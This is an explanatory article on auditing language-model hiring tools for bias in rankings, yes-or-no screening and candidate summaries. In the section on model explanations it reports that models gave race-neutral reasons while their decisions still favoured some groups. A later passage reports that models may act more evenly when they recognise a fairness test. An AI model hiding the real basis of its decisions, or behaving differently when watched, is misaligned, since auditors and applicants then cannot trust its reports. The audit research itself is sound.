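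On average, 45.75% of résumés in the models' top five dropped out after a name change that signalled a different gender or race. Longer lists were more stable, but every model still excluded more than 12% of résumés from the top 100. Across list lengths, the average exclusion rate was almost the same for gender changes (31.8%) and race changes (31.7%).

Cohere's model had the highest non-uniformity of the four and the lowest exclusion. It can have both because non-uniformity rises when a model consistently favours one group, even slightly, while exclusion counts any movement out of the list, whichever group benefits.

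### Subtracting the instability

As a control, Seshadri and colleagues swapped names within a group, replacing one White woman's name, for example, with another that was about equally common. Exclusion was about as high as when they swapped names between groups. This makes the loss of nearly half the top five after a name swap much harder to interpret as severe discrimination.

The researchers also tested changes unrelated to identity. In one test they swapped ten random characters for neighbouring keys, as in a typing error, and in another they replaced line breaks with spaces. These edits usually moved candidates less than changing the names did. In Mistral's model, however, replacing the line breaks removed 73% of the top five, far more than changing the names did.

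One reason is that the highest-ranked résumés owe their position partly to luck. The exact wording of a top-five résumé likely happened to suit the model, and even a harmless edit can remove that advantage. Some exclusion would therefore occur even if the model had no bias.

An auditor should subtract this instability before inferring bias. If 46% of résumés drop out after a swap between groups and 43% after a swap within a group, only the remaining 3 points can be evidence of racial or gender bias. Both figures are estimates, so the auditor must also check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

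Another check is to compare the two directions of a swap. If changing names only makes a model's rankings unstable, changing a man's name to a woman's should cause about as many exclusions as the reverse. In Mistral's model, 63% of top-five résumés dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, and 28% when a woman's became a man's. Instability alone can't easily explain that gap, and the same model also ranked White men first most often. The other three models excluded more résumés when a woman's name became a man's than the reverse, and more when a White name became a Black one.

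The racial asymmetry grew when the researchers added awards, clubs and volunteering that matched the name. These details raised exclusion by 16 points for changes from White to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to White. The researchers added the same kind of text in both cases, so this difference is better evidence of bias than the 45.75% average.

### Order effects in ranking prompts

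Ranking prompts are unstable in a different way. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four current open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, from software to surgery. They began with a résumé that met all the requirements for a job, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger. Fifteen experts in these fields reviewed this order and agreed with it 81% of the time on average.

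Given two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. With four résumés, the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate did best when listed last, and did worse the closer they were to the top of the list.

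The order of résumés can affect fairness even if names don't influence the model's rankings. Software might list applicants alphabetically or by date of application, and groups may not be evenly spread in either order. Order can also distort an audit's results. If an auditor always puts Emily's résumé before Lakisha's and the model tends to favor whichever comes last, the result will look like a preference for Black women.

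The remedy is to run each comparison with the candidates in every possible order and average the results. Four candidates have only 24 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so for a shortlist of realistic length the auditor has to use a random sample of orders.

Averaging over orders doesn't remove the influence of the other candidates. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. In one prompt, the model had to hire a nurse. Candidate A had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while Candidate B had the reverse. The prompt described the two skills as equally important, so neither candidate was clearly better.

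The researchers then added C, with two years and five. C is worse than A on both counts but has more patient care than B. Adding C made the models more likely to choose A, although C's presence is no reason to prefer A to B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have found it in human recruiters too. It appeared in both models for nearly all of the six occupations tested, even after averaging over every order of the candidates. With GPT-3.5, the size of the effect also depended on C's gender.

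A name-swap test of a ranking prompt therefore has to keep the rest of the list fixed, and its result applies only to lists like that one. In résumé search, by contrast, C could take a place on the shortlist but could not change whether A ranked above B.

### Whether the tool picks the better candidate

A tool that always chooses the last résumé it reads would be useless for hiring, but it would pass a name-swap test run in both orders because each candidate would win half the time. Ranking tools, like screening prompts, therefore also need a validity test, which checks whether the tool responds to qualifications.

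Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 job descriptions. They then made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications and a weaker one by removing the same number of required ones. One candidate in each pair has all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more, so it is clear which is better qualified.

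The researchers also made equal pairs, which had equivalent qualifications in different words and different demographic cues. The right answer for these pairs is to decline to choose. The researchers call success on unequal pairs criterion validity and success on equal pairs discriminant validity.

The table shows five of the nine models they tested. The ranges in the middle columns cover résumés written by two models, and the last column is for software engineering jobs.

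| Model | Picks the better candidate when one qualification differs | When three differ | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The larger and newer models did better, and developers have released stronger ones since. But the column for one qualification is probably the most relevant to a crowded applicant pool, where many candidates near the cut-off differ only slightly. In that column, even the best model failed to choose the better candidate in roughly one pair in ten. When they erred, most models usually declined to choose rather than choosing the weaker candidate. Declining is the safer error if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but not if the software has to fill a shortlist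 regardless.

Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 96% of the pairs with equally qualified candidates, but also in about half of the pairs where one candidate was better by a single qualification. Much of its apparent fairness therefore comes from a general tendency not to choose, which an auditor would miss by testing only equal pairs.

These scores are probably too high. On real résumés posted online, criterion validity was 9 points lower on average. The test also treats every qualification as equally important and leaves out the harder and more common case in which each candidate is stronger in some respect.

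Roy and colleagues put names associated with different castes on the same résumés and asked for scores out of 100, not rankings. Overall, surname category had no significant effect on the scores. But when the researchers removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 with the full résumé. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and others went in the opposite direction, so these cases are not evidence of caste bias. They do suggest that an applicant's score can depend heavily on an irrelevant detail even when group averages match.

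*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name than without one, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. Comparing only the three groups could miss this penalty because all of them lost points, so an audit needs the nameless résumé as a control to detect it.

Validity doesn't guarantee fairness either. A tool could break every tie in favour of the same group without lowering its criterion validity score, because the test doesn't score choices between equally qualified candidates. Castleman and colleagues tested for this bias by making models choose between such candidates. Several models chose White men least often, while GPT-5 chose all four groups at nearly the same rate. The gaps shrank or reversed for a sales position that required German, so a tie-breaking test for software engineers can't replace one for the job an employer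 is filling.

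## How realistic context changes the result of a test

Besides a résumé and a job title, an employer's prompt to a recruiting assistant may include the company's name, a page about its values and a rule about how selective to be. Many paired-résumé tests leave out these extra details. In June 2025, Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic published *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, which measures how much such details change the results.

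### Adding a company's name and values

Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés of information technology workers and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a White or Black man or woman. They prompted the model to act as a candidate screening agent and answer yes or no.

Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The legal reminder was a brief statement that discrimination is illegal. The two-way ban forbade both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them, and warned of legal consequences. The assumptions check told the model to check whether a missing requirement was necessary for the job. The neutrality policy set out principles of equal treatment in three paragraphs.

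With this bare prompt, the race gaps were small, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added that the job was at Meta, named three cities, and pasted in the culture page from Meta's careers site. The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from the study's data. A positive gap means the model advanced Black-coded names more often than White-coded ones.

| Model | Race gap, bare prompt (points) | Race gap with Meta's text (points) | Share advanced, bare prompt | Share advanced with Meta's text |
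|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |

Women also gained, though usually by less. GPT-4o favoured them by 3.8 points even with the bare prompt, so the starting point was slightly biased. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same directions.

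Some of these gaps would fail the four-fifths rule. With Meta's text and the legal reminder, Mistral advanced 66 of 222 applications with White-coded names and 98 of 222 with Black-coded names, an impact ratio of 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The researchers also asked three models to explain their reasoning before answering. With Meta's text in the prompt, Gemini's race gap almost disappeared and GPT-4o's fell from 6.6 to just under 4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, had a gap of about 2 points. When the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, the gaps rose to about 8 points for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o. In one of these runs, GPT-4o advanced 14 of 222 White-coded applications and 28 of 222 Black-coded ones. The gap was 6 points, but White-coded applications advanced at half the rate of Black-coded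 ones.

Part of the explanation may be that the added text made the models stricter, which may have put more candidates near the threshold, where a slight preference can change the decision. Consistent with this, the largest gaps in the table mostly appear where the model advanced the fewest candidates. The results with reasoning also fit, because the three models advanced 80% to 87% of candidates when they reasoned without the 10% rule, and far fewer with it. But strictness probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since GPT-4o rejected a quarter of candidates under the bare prompt and still had a race gap of only about 1 point. An auditor could separate the effect of strictness from other effects of the added text by making the bare prompt stricter until it advances as many candidates as the realistic one, then comparing the gaps.

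### Diversity language and anti-bias instructions

Meta's page included statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the section containing these statements and repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found gaps of similar size.

This rules out the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the context matters. The shortened page still contained milder phrases such as "Serve everyone", and a company's name may trigger associations the model learned from its training text. The prompts also described the jobs only as mid-level information technology roles, without duties or requirements, so even the realistic version was much less detailed than a real job posting.

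None of the four anti-bias instructions worked best for every model. With Meta's text, the two-way ban held Mistral's race gap to 4 points, while the other three instructions left it at 13 to 15. For Gemini, the same ban left a gap of 11 points, about twice the gap left by the assumptions check. An employer therefore could not assume that an instruction that worked for one model would work for another.

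Because every prompt contained an instruction, the study cannot show how large the gaps would have been without one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared scores with and without an instruction. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each one under 12 male and 12 female names. Without the instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a scale of 1 to 10. When told to disregard name and gender completely, the models still scored women 0.14 points higher, and the reduction was no larger than chance could produce.

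Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, which was inevitable because only the name distinguished the male and female versions. But when a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate the candidate in 42% of requests.

### What the models gave as reasons

Many recruiting assistants can explain their recommendations, but the explanations may not reveal bias to an auditor. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations from models that had reasoned before answering, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason, even where the decisions showed a significant gap between groups.

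They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, using its built-in reasoning mode. In a scenario with 20 interview places for more than 200 applicants, it advanced Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the identity cue, and neither race nor gender appeared in the reasoning for any of them.

In one example, the model evaluated the same military IT specialist's résumé under two names. It advanced Tamika Williams because her government experience was transferable, and it rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Both explanations also criticised the résumé's format. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only that one.

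Some of the 63 changes may have been noise, in which case the model had no demographic cause to mention. But noise would not consistently favour the same groups, so it cannot easily explain the overall gap.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger set of résumés derived from the same study, with seven models and a software engineering job. The researchers automated much of the work with language models. One suggested features that might affect a decision, another created versions of each résumé with and without the feature, and a third checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited the feature. They counted a bias as unstated if the feature significantly changed decisions but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions.

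Five of the seven models had an unstated bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of candidates with Black-associated names or affiliations. Most of these gaps were between 3 and 5 points. The method also found a bias nobody had thought to test for, a 4-point advantage for Spanish speakers in the model QwQ-32B, although the job didn't require Spanish. To check that the method worked, the team secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases, and the method detected the bias in 85% of them.

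Mentions of race can also mislead an auditor. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. An auditor who counted such mentions would rank Grok as far more biased than GPT-4.1, yet both models had race gaps of about 3 points in hiring.

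Asking a model about its views is no better. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models how strongly they agreed with statements about employment. All ten leaned towards older workers over younger ones and towards the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable. But *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten models choose between candidates, and the main disadvantage was for older applicants. The two studies used different questions and didn't test exactly the same models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a model's statement that career gaps don't matter is weak evidence of how it would treat the accountant with a three-year gap.

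An auditor can therefore use explanations to form hypotheses about a tool, but has to compare decisions to test those hypotheses. If a vendor reads 500 explanations and finds no mention of sex, it still doesn't know whether sex affected the 500 decisions.

### Editing the model's activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender from inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If the activations for Black and White applicants differ in a consistent way, a researcher can find that difference and remove it at each layer.

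1. Run the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. (The researchers also divided each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot would not dominate.) Scale the direction to length 1 and call it u.
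3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and we leave out the division. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), so the unit vector u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, with a midpoint of 4.5. An application with the activation (4, 6) lies at 7.2, which is 2.7 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2.38, 3.84). Once every application is edited this way, they all lie at 4.5 along u. Differences perpendicular to u, which might represent experience or education, stay the same.

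The researchers applied the edit to the four models in the table whose weights (internal parameters) are public. They report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

Those figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 and 1.8 points under two of the instructions and Black candidates by 0.9 and 1.8 points under the other two, but the average is only 0.6 points. In one case, with the assumptions check, Gemma-3 12B's advantage for women rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit. With about 220 pairs in each run, chance could account for some of these differences. The edit still greatly reduced the largest race gaps, but an employer using one prompt would get the gap for that prompt, not the average.

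The researchers checked whether the edit reduced the models' general ability using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The edit also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B advanced 48% of White-coded and 59% of Black-coded applications before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards. MMLU does not measure whether the additional candidates deserved to advance, so an employer would need a separate test of whether the edited model still picks the better applicant.

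Edits can have other side effects too. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025), which tested related methods on a collection of stereotyped sentences, warns that reducing one bias can worsen others.

### The college-affiliation test

Karvonen and Marks also gathered evidence about how models infer race. They removed the names from the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. The researchers chose colleges of roughly similar academic standing and matched them by region.

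With Meta's text, all four open-weight models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, by averages of 2.3 to 7.6 points. Deleting names would therefore not have prevented the bias.

A college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race, so the gap alone doesn't show which of these the models responded to. The researchers had calculated the race direction from unrelated texts about invented people, and removing it reduced the gaps for three of the models to about 1 point or less. For Gemma-3 12B, a 7.6-point gap became a gap of about 2 points in favour of the predominantly White colleges. If prestige had caused the original gaps, removing information about race should have made less difference.

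An outside auditor can rarely run this kind of test on a commercial tool. The edit requires access to the model's weights and control of the computer that runs it. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that customers who reach models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini through an online interface have neither, so they can change only the prompt or the input. An auditor of a recruiting assistant may have even less access, because the vendor can also keep the prompt secret. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could make the edit or let an auditor do so.

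### Results on newer models

The models in the 2025 study are now outdated, and tests of newer ones give mixed results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant gaps with minimal prompts when it tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. These models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so many decisions could have changed. The gap between Black-coded and White-coded names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. Rewording the instructions made no difference.

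That result matches the bare-prompt column of the table. The study did not add company text, so it doesn't show whether such text would produce a gap in the newer models.

Bone and colleagues came closer to real hiring by generating job vacancies and candidate profiles for 76 occupations from large collections of online job advertisements and career profiles. They tested ten open-weight models, all released in 2025 or later, before and after post-training, and changed the name and graduation date of one of the two candidates in each comparison. After post-training, the models were better at choosing candidates whose skills matched the job, but they were also 3.6 points less likely to choose an applicant over 45. This drop for older applicants occurred in eight of the ten models. A test limited to race and gender, like the 2025 study, would not have detected it.

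The role a prompt assigns to a model can change the result. Keita and colleagues told models to act either as a regular recruiter or as a senior HR expert. In a follow-up test on 300 résumés that differed only in name, title and pronouns, three of four models gave the male version a significantly higher salary estimate when acting as the recruiter, but only one did when acting as the expert.

Such differences may arise because models recognise a bare prompt as a test and answer more carefully. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found a similar pattern when 14 models divided $10,000 among people requesting financial aid. The models usually split the money equally when the requests were identical except for the applicants' names. When the requests also differed in other ways, which made the test harder to spot, the gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

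But equal treatment of identical requests may simply be correct. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found that models also gave tied rankings to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When researchers asked the models an open-ended question about what a request was for, the models described almost none of the single-candidate prompts as fairness tests. Test recognition is therefore a weak explanation for the small gaps found when models screen candidates one at a time with a bare prompt.

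### Sampling prompts and repeating the audit

If the result depends on the prompt, an auditor has to sample prompts as well as résumés. Suppose the true gap varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. An auditor can measure the gap for a single prompt almost perfectly by testing more résumé pairs, but that gap could still differ from the tool's average by about 4 points. With 16 randomly chosen prompts and enough pairs for each, the error in the estimated average falls to about 4 / √16 = 1 point.

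For the accounting job, the auditor would sample recruiters' prompts from the employer's logs, including the job postings, company text and limits on how many candidates to advance. The test should also use the recruiters' model settings, including whether the model reasons before it answers. The auditor should report the gap for each prompt along with the average.

Two precautions prevent false alarms. First, each group's names must appear on the same applications under every wording. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, one reworded prompt seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the sampling scheme had put their names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared identical applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Second, the auditor needs to repeat identical prompts to measure how much scores vary by chance. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the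 names, the male and female prompts became identical, yet 17% of pairs still got different scores.

The format of the question can also create a gap. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing models to choose between two résumés produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 that came from the format and the order of the résumés, not from bias. If the employer's tool allows ties, the audit should allow them too.

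An audit also goes out of date when the employer or vendor changes the model, the prompt or the selection rule. Under the 10% rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced about 62% of candidates, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, rejected nearly all of them. An employer who upgraded without changing the prompt would therefore have rejected far more candidates. Rerunning a fixed set of résumé pairs after each change is an easy way to catch such a shift, but a new job posting or company description requires a fresh sample of prompts.

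## Tests of candidate summaries and written assessments

When a recruiting assistant answers yes or no, an auditor can count how many women and men it advances. When it writes summaries, there is no selection rate until a recruiter reads them and decides whom to call, so the auditor has to compare two summaries and work out which differences would matter to that recruiter.

In the accountant's case, the assistant might write that she "has run the month-end close for nine years" if she has one name, and that she "reports experience with month-end close" if she has another. Both statements are accurate, but the second suggests that her experience needs checking and omits its length. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't tell that anything was left out. A summary could also give a full sentence to the gap and two words to her licence, or call her "dependable" where it would have called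 a man "a leader".

### Omission and emphasis

The best evidence on what summaries leave out comes from social care, not hiring. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. Rickman made a second version of each person's notes with the gender changed, then had four models summarise both versions.

Summaries by Google's Gemma, released in 2024, tended to understate women's needs. One man's summary listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications". Gemma described several men as having a "complex medical history" and the matching women as just having a medical history. Overall, it used about 5% more physical-health terms for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure.

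A gap like Gemma's could arise because the model omitted women's diagnoses or because it invented diagnoses for men. Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models. Omission therefore explains nearly all of the difference in diagnoses.

A sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a text is, would have been misleading. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than those of men, partly because they focused less on illness, but people get care according to need, so a positive summary could mean less help. The scoring tools were also unreliable. One of the three that Rickman tried gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes, before any model had summarised them, so he dropped it. The other two had a correlation of only 0.09.

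A summary can also mislead by leaving out context. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview in which a man recounted early success at school and a later addiction connected to his family. A model's summary described his whole life as having revolved around addiction. In hiring, a summary could similarly report the accountant's gap but omit the reason she gave for it.

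### Differences by race and gender in résumé summaries

Seshadri and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on résumés with the names of Black and White men and women. The prompt asked for 100 or 200 words on the résumé and the candidate's suitability for a role. It gave a job title but no job posting, so the models had few requirements to compare the candidate with.

The team scored each summary on five measures:

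- **Reading ease** rises as sentences and words get shorter.
- **Reading time** depends on the number of characters.
- **Polarity** runs from −1 for negative wording to 1 for positive wording.
- **Subjectivity** runs from 0 for factual wording to 1 for opinion.
- **Regard** is a trained classifier's estimate of how favourably a text presents someone.

None of these measures can tell an auditor whether a summary left out the accountant's licence.

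For each measure, the team ran a paired t-test, which averages the differences between the two summaries in each pair and divides by the standard error of that average. Suppose polarity averages 0.01 higher for White names across 525 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t = 0.01 / (0.1 / √525) ≈ 2.3, which is significant before any correction for multiple tests, although no recruiter would notice a shift of 0.01. Now suppose polarity rises by 0.2 in half the pairs and falls by 0.2 in the other half. The average difference is zero, so the result is not significant, even though every candidate's summary changed noticeably.

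The team ran 960 tests, one for each combination of model, measure, comparison and prompt setting, and reported the percentage of tests with a significant difference after correction. Summaries differed by race in up to 20% of tests and by gender in up to 3%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average for race, at 16.8%, or about 13 of its 80 race tests. Command-R's summaries had no significant differences by race.

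The 20% figure, like the 85.1% figure for résumé search, is a share of significance tests, although Seshadri and colleagues also restate it as the share of candidates whom a model might describe in less preferable ways. The tests count differences in either direction, so the figure can't show which group was described less favorably. The researchers also link the figure to résumés that had race-matched awards, clubs and volunteering added along with the name. Those résumés contained different text, so accurate summaries of them would differ too.

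Six human-resources professionals compared 200 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included numbers, how much of the résumé they covered, or whether they stressed individual or team achievements. The pairs did not vary race or gender. Four of the six preferred summaries with numbers and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly preferred an emphasis on individual achievement, while another strongly disliked it.

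All five measures detected differences between these summaries. This is some evidence that the measures respond to wording that recruiters care about, but it doesn't show that recruiters would care about every difference the measures detect. The split in preferences is also a problem for an auditor, because the same change in wording could help a candidate with one recruiter and hurt them with another.

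### Summaries written for a particular job

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, gave real job postings to four models, GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight ones. They built 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of occupational tasks and matched each with three postings. Each résumé appeared under eight different names, one for a man and one for a woman from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The models wrote nearly a million summaries.

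Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to state facts from the résumé, and the last, the fit sentence, had to explain how the candidate's experience matched the job. The prompt also told the models to avoid gendered pronouns, and the summaries almost never included the candidate's name, so any effect on a reader had to come from the wording.

On average, the name made almost no difference. Length varied by less than one word between groups, and sentiment by about 0.01 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were mostly accurate. The team used an automated checker to flag sentences that the résumé might not support, then reviewed 50 of them by hand. Forty were fair paraphrases, seven added some evaluation, and three contained invented facts. Counting every flag as an error would greatly overstate the number of errors.

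The fit sentence varied more, though mainly in extreme cases. The team ran every prompt twice and set a threshold for the difference between outputs that only 5% of reruns under the same name exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name produced a difference above that threshold. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate stayed close to 5%. For the open-weight models, name changes involving some groups exceeded the threshold 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as reruns did.

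One measure was agency, meaning how far the text presents someone as taking initiative and being in charge. For a chief executive's job, Llama attributed "the ability to direct staff" to a candidate with an Asian woman's name and "staff management" to the same candidate with a Black man's name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agency classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90, though a human reader might hardly notice the difference between them.

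To see whether such wording could affect decisions, the team had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. They counted how often two versions of a candidate fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. Eight versions make 28 pairs, and if k versions pass, k(8 − k) of those pairs contain one pass and one fail. If six pass, for example, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. These are the average flip rates for summaries written by Gemma:

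| Text the model scored | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini scoring | Flip rate, Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fit sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| All four sentences | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With the full résumé, Black and Hispanic women tended to score slightly higher and White men lowest. With the fit sentence alone, GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no significant difference between groups, but more decisions flipped. Nghiem and colleagues use the term "symmetric instability" for this pattern, in which individual results change but no group consistently gains. GPT-oss-120b's yes-or-no answers showed the same pattern.

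The full summaries give less cause for concern. Compared with the résumé, they produced fewer flips when GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and more when Gemma did. But among the tenth of candidates whose fit sentences varied most in agency, 15.2% had scores that differed by two points or more across names when the models read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumé. Differences in agency and subjectivity explained only 9% to 17% of the variation in how far the fit scores diverged.

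It is also unclear how much of the instability is related to race or gender. The reruns used identical prompts at temperature zero, where a model tends to give the same output, and Gemma's agency score did not change in 77% of them. Any edit to the prompt would probably cause more variation than the reruns did, even swapping one White woman's name for another. The team did not test such a swap.

The team found that large changes were less common between two names of the same race than between names of different races, and took this as evidence that the demographic contrast matters. But they gave the man and woman in each racial group the same surname, so comparisons within a race changed only the first name, while comparisons across races changed both names. This difference could explain the result without any reaction to race.

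Most of the candidates affected by a name change had unstable summaries anyway. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused a large shift, a rerun under the same name caused one too. An employer can therefore generate each summary twice and send candidates whose summaries differ a lot to a human reader, without needing any information about race or gender.

### One candidate, several outputs

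An assistant that writes about a candidate may also suggest a salary or other suitable jobs. Keita and colleagues tested whether these outputs agree. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave every version to five models in each of two roles, regular recruiter and senior HR expert. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a rationale of up to three sentences.

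Average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The rationales for women contained a larger share of adjectives about warmth than those for men, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and a smaller share about agency, by 0.33 to 2.09 points.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more agentic language in recommendation letters for men and more communal language in letters for women. But *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad difference of this kind in German résumés that models wrote for men and women.

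In the audit by Keita and colleagues, most of the contrast between the men's and women's rationales came from the résumés. The models often repeated the gendered words, such as "empathetic" and "decisive", that the researchers had added. To measure the models' own contribution, the researchers removed the words added to either version from both rationales. Removing only the words added to each candidate's own résumé would have created a false gap. For example, "strong" appeared only in men's résumés, so it would have been removed from the men's rationales but not the women's. As a check, the researchers copied each man's rationale onto the matching woman's version and confirmed that the method found no difference.

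Without the added words, the warmth gap for models in the recruiter role shrank to between 0 and 1.26 points. However, 70% of DeepSeek's gap remained, so copying does not explain the whole gap.

The team's follow-up on 300 résumés paired each name with each set of words to separate the two causes. Changing only the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on warmth or agency in one of 16 comparisons, where the male version received the less agentic description.

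The results for GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter role illustrate how the choice of output can change an auditor's conclusion:

| Output | Male version compared with female version |
|---|---|
| Salary estimate | $899 higher (1.2%) |
| First suggested job is managerial | 1.3 points more often |
| Warmth adjectives in the rationale | 2.28 points fewer |
| Warmth adjectives, added words removed | 0.06 points fewer, not significant |
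| Sentiment of the rationale, from −1 to 1 | 0.004 lower |

A fair result on one output is weak evidence about the others. An auditor would find little wrong in the rationales after allowing for the added words, but would conclude from the salaries that the model undervalues women.

The job lists could also have misled an auditor. The team compared the top five suggestions using the Jaccard index, the number of titles in both lists divided by the number of distinct titles across the two. Two lists of five that share three titles score 3/7, or 0.43. GPT-4o-mini's lists for men and women averaged 0.37, which could suggest steering towards different careers. But in a small check on eight résumés, changing the gender changed the list no more than repeating the identical prompt did. Lists for men and women scored 0.53, and two answers to the same prompt scored 0.52.

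### How to test a summary of fit

All of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. The yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues includes newer models but doesn't show how they describe people. An employer that uses a current model to summarise candidates' fit needs to run its own test, which could go as follows.

1. Collect résumés, along with the job postings and prompts that recruiters actually use. Make versions of each résumé with at least two names from every group, so that swaps within a group can serve as a control.
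2. Before generating any summaries, list the facts in each résumé that bear on the posting's requirements, and any that could count against the candidate.
3. Generate many summaries of each version at the tool's normal settings.
4. Split every summary into single claims, and trace each claim to the résumé or the posting.
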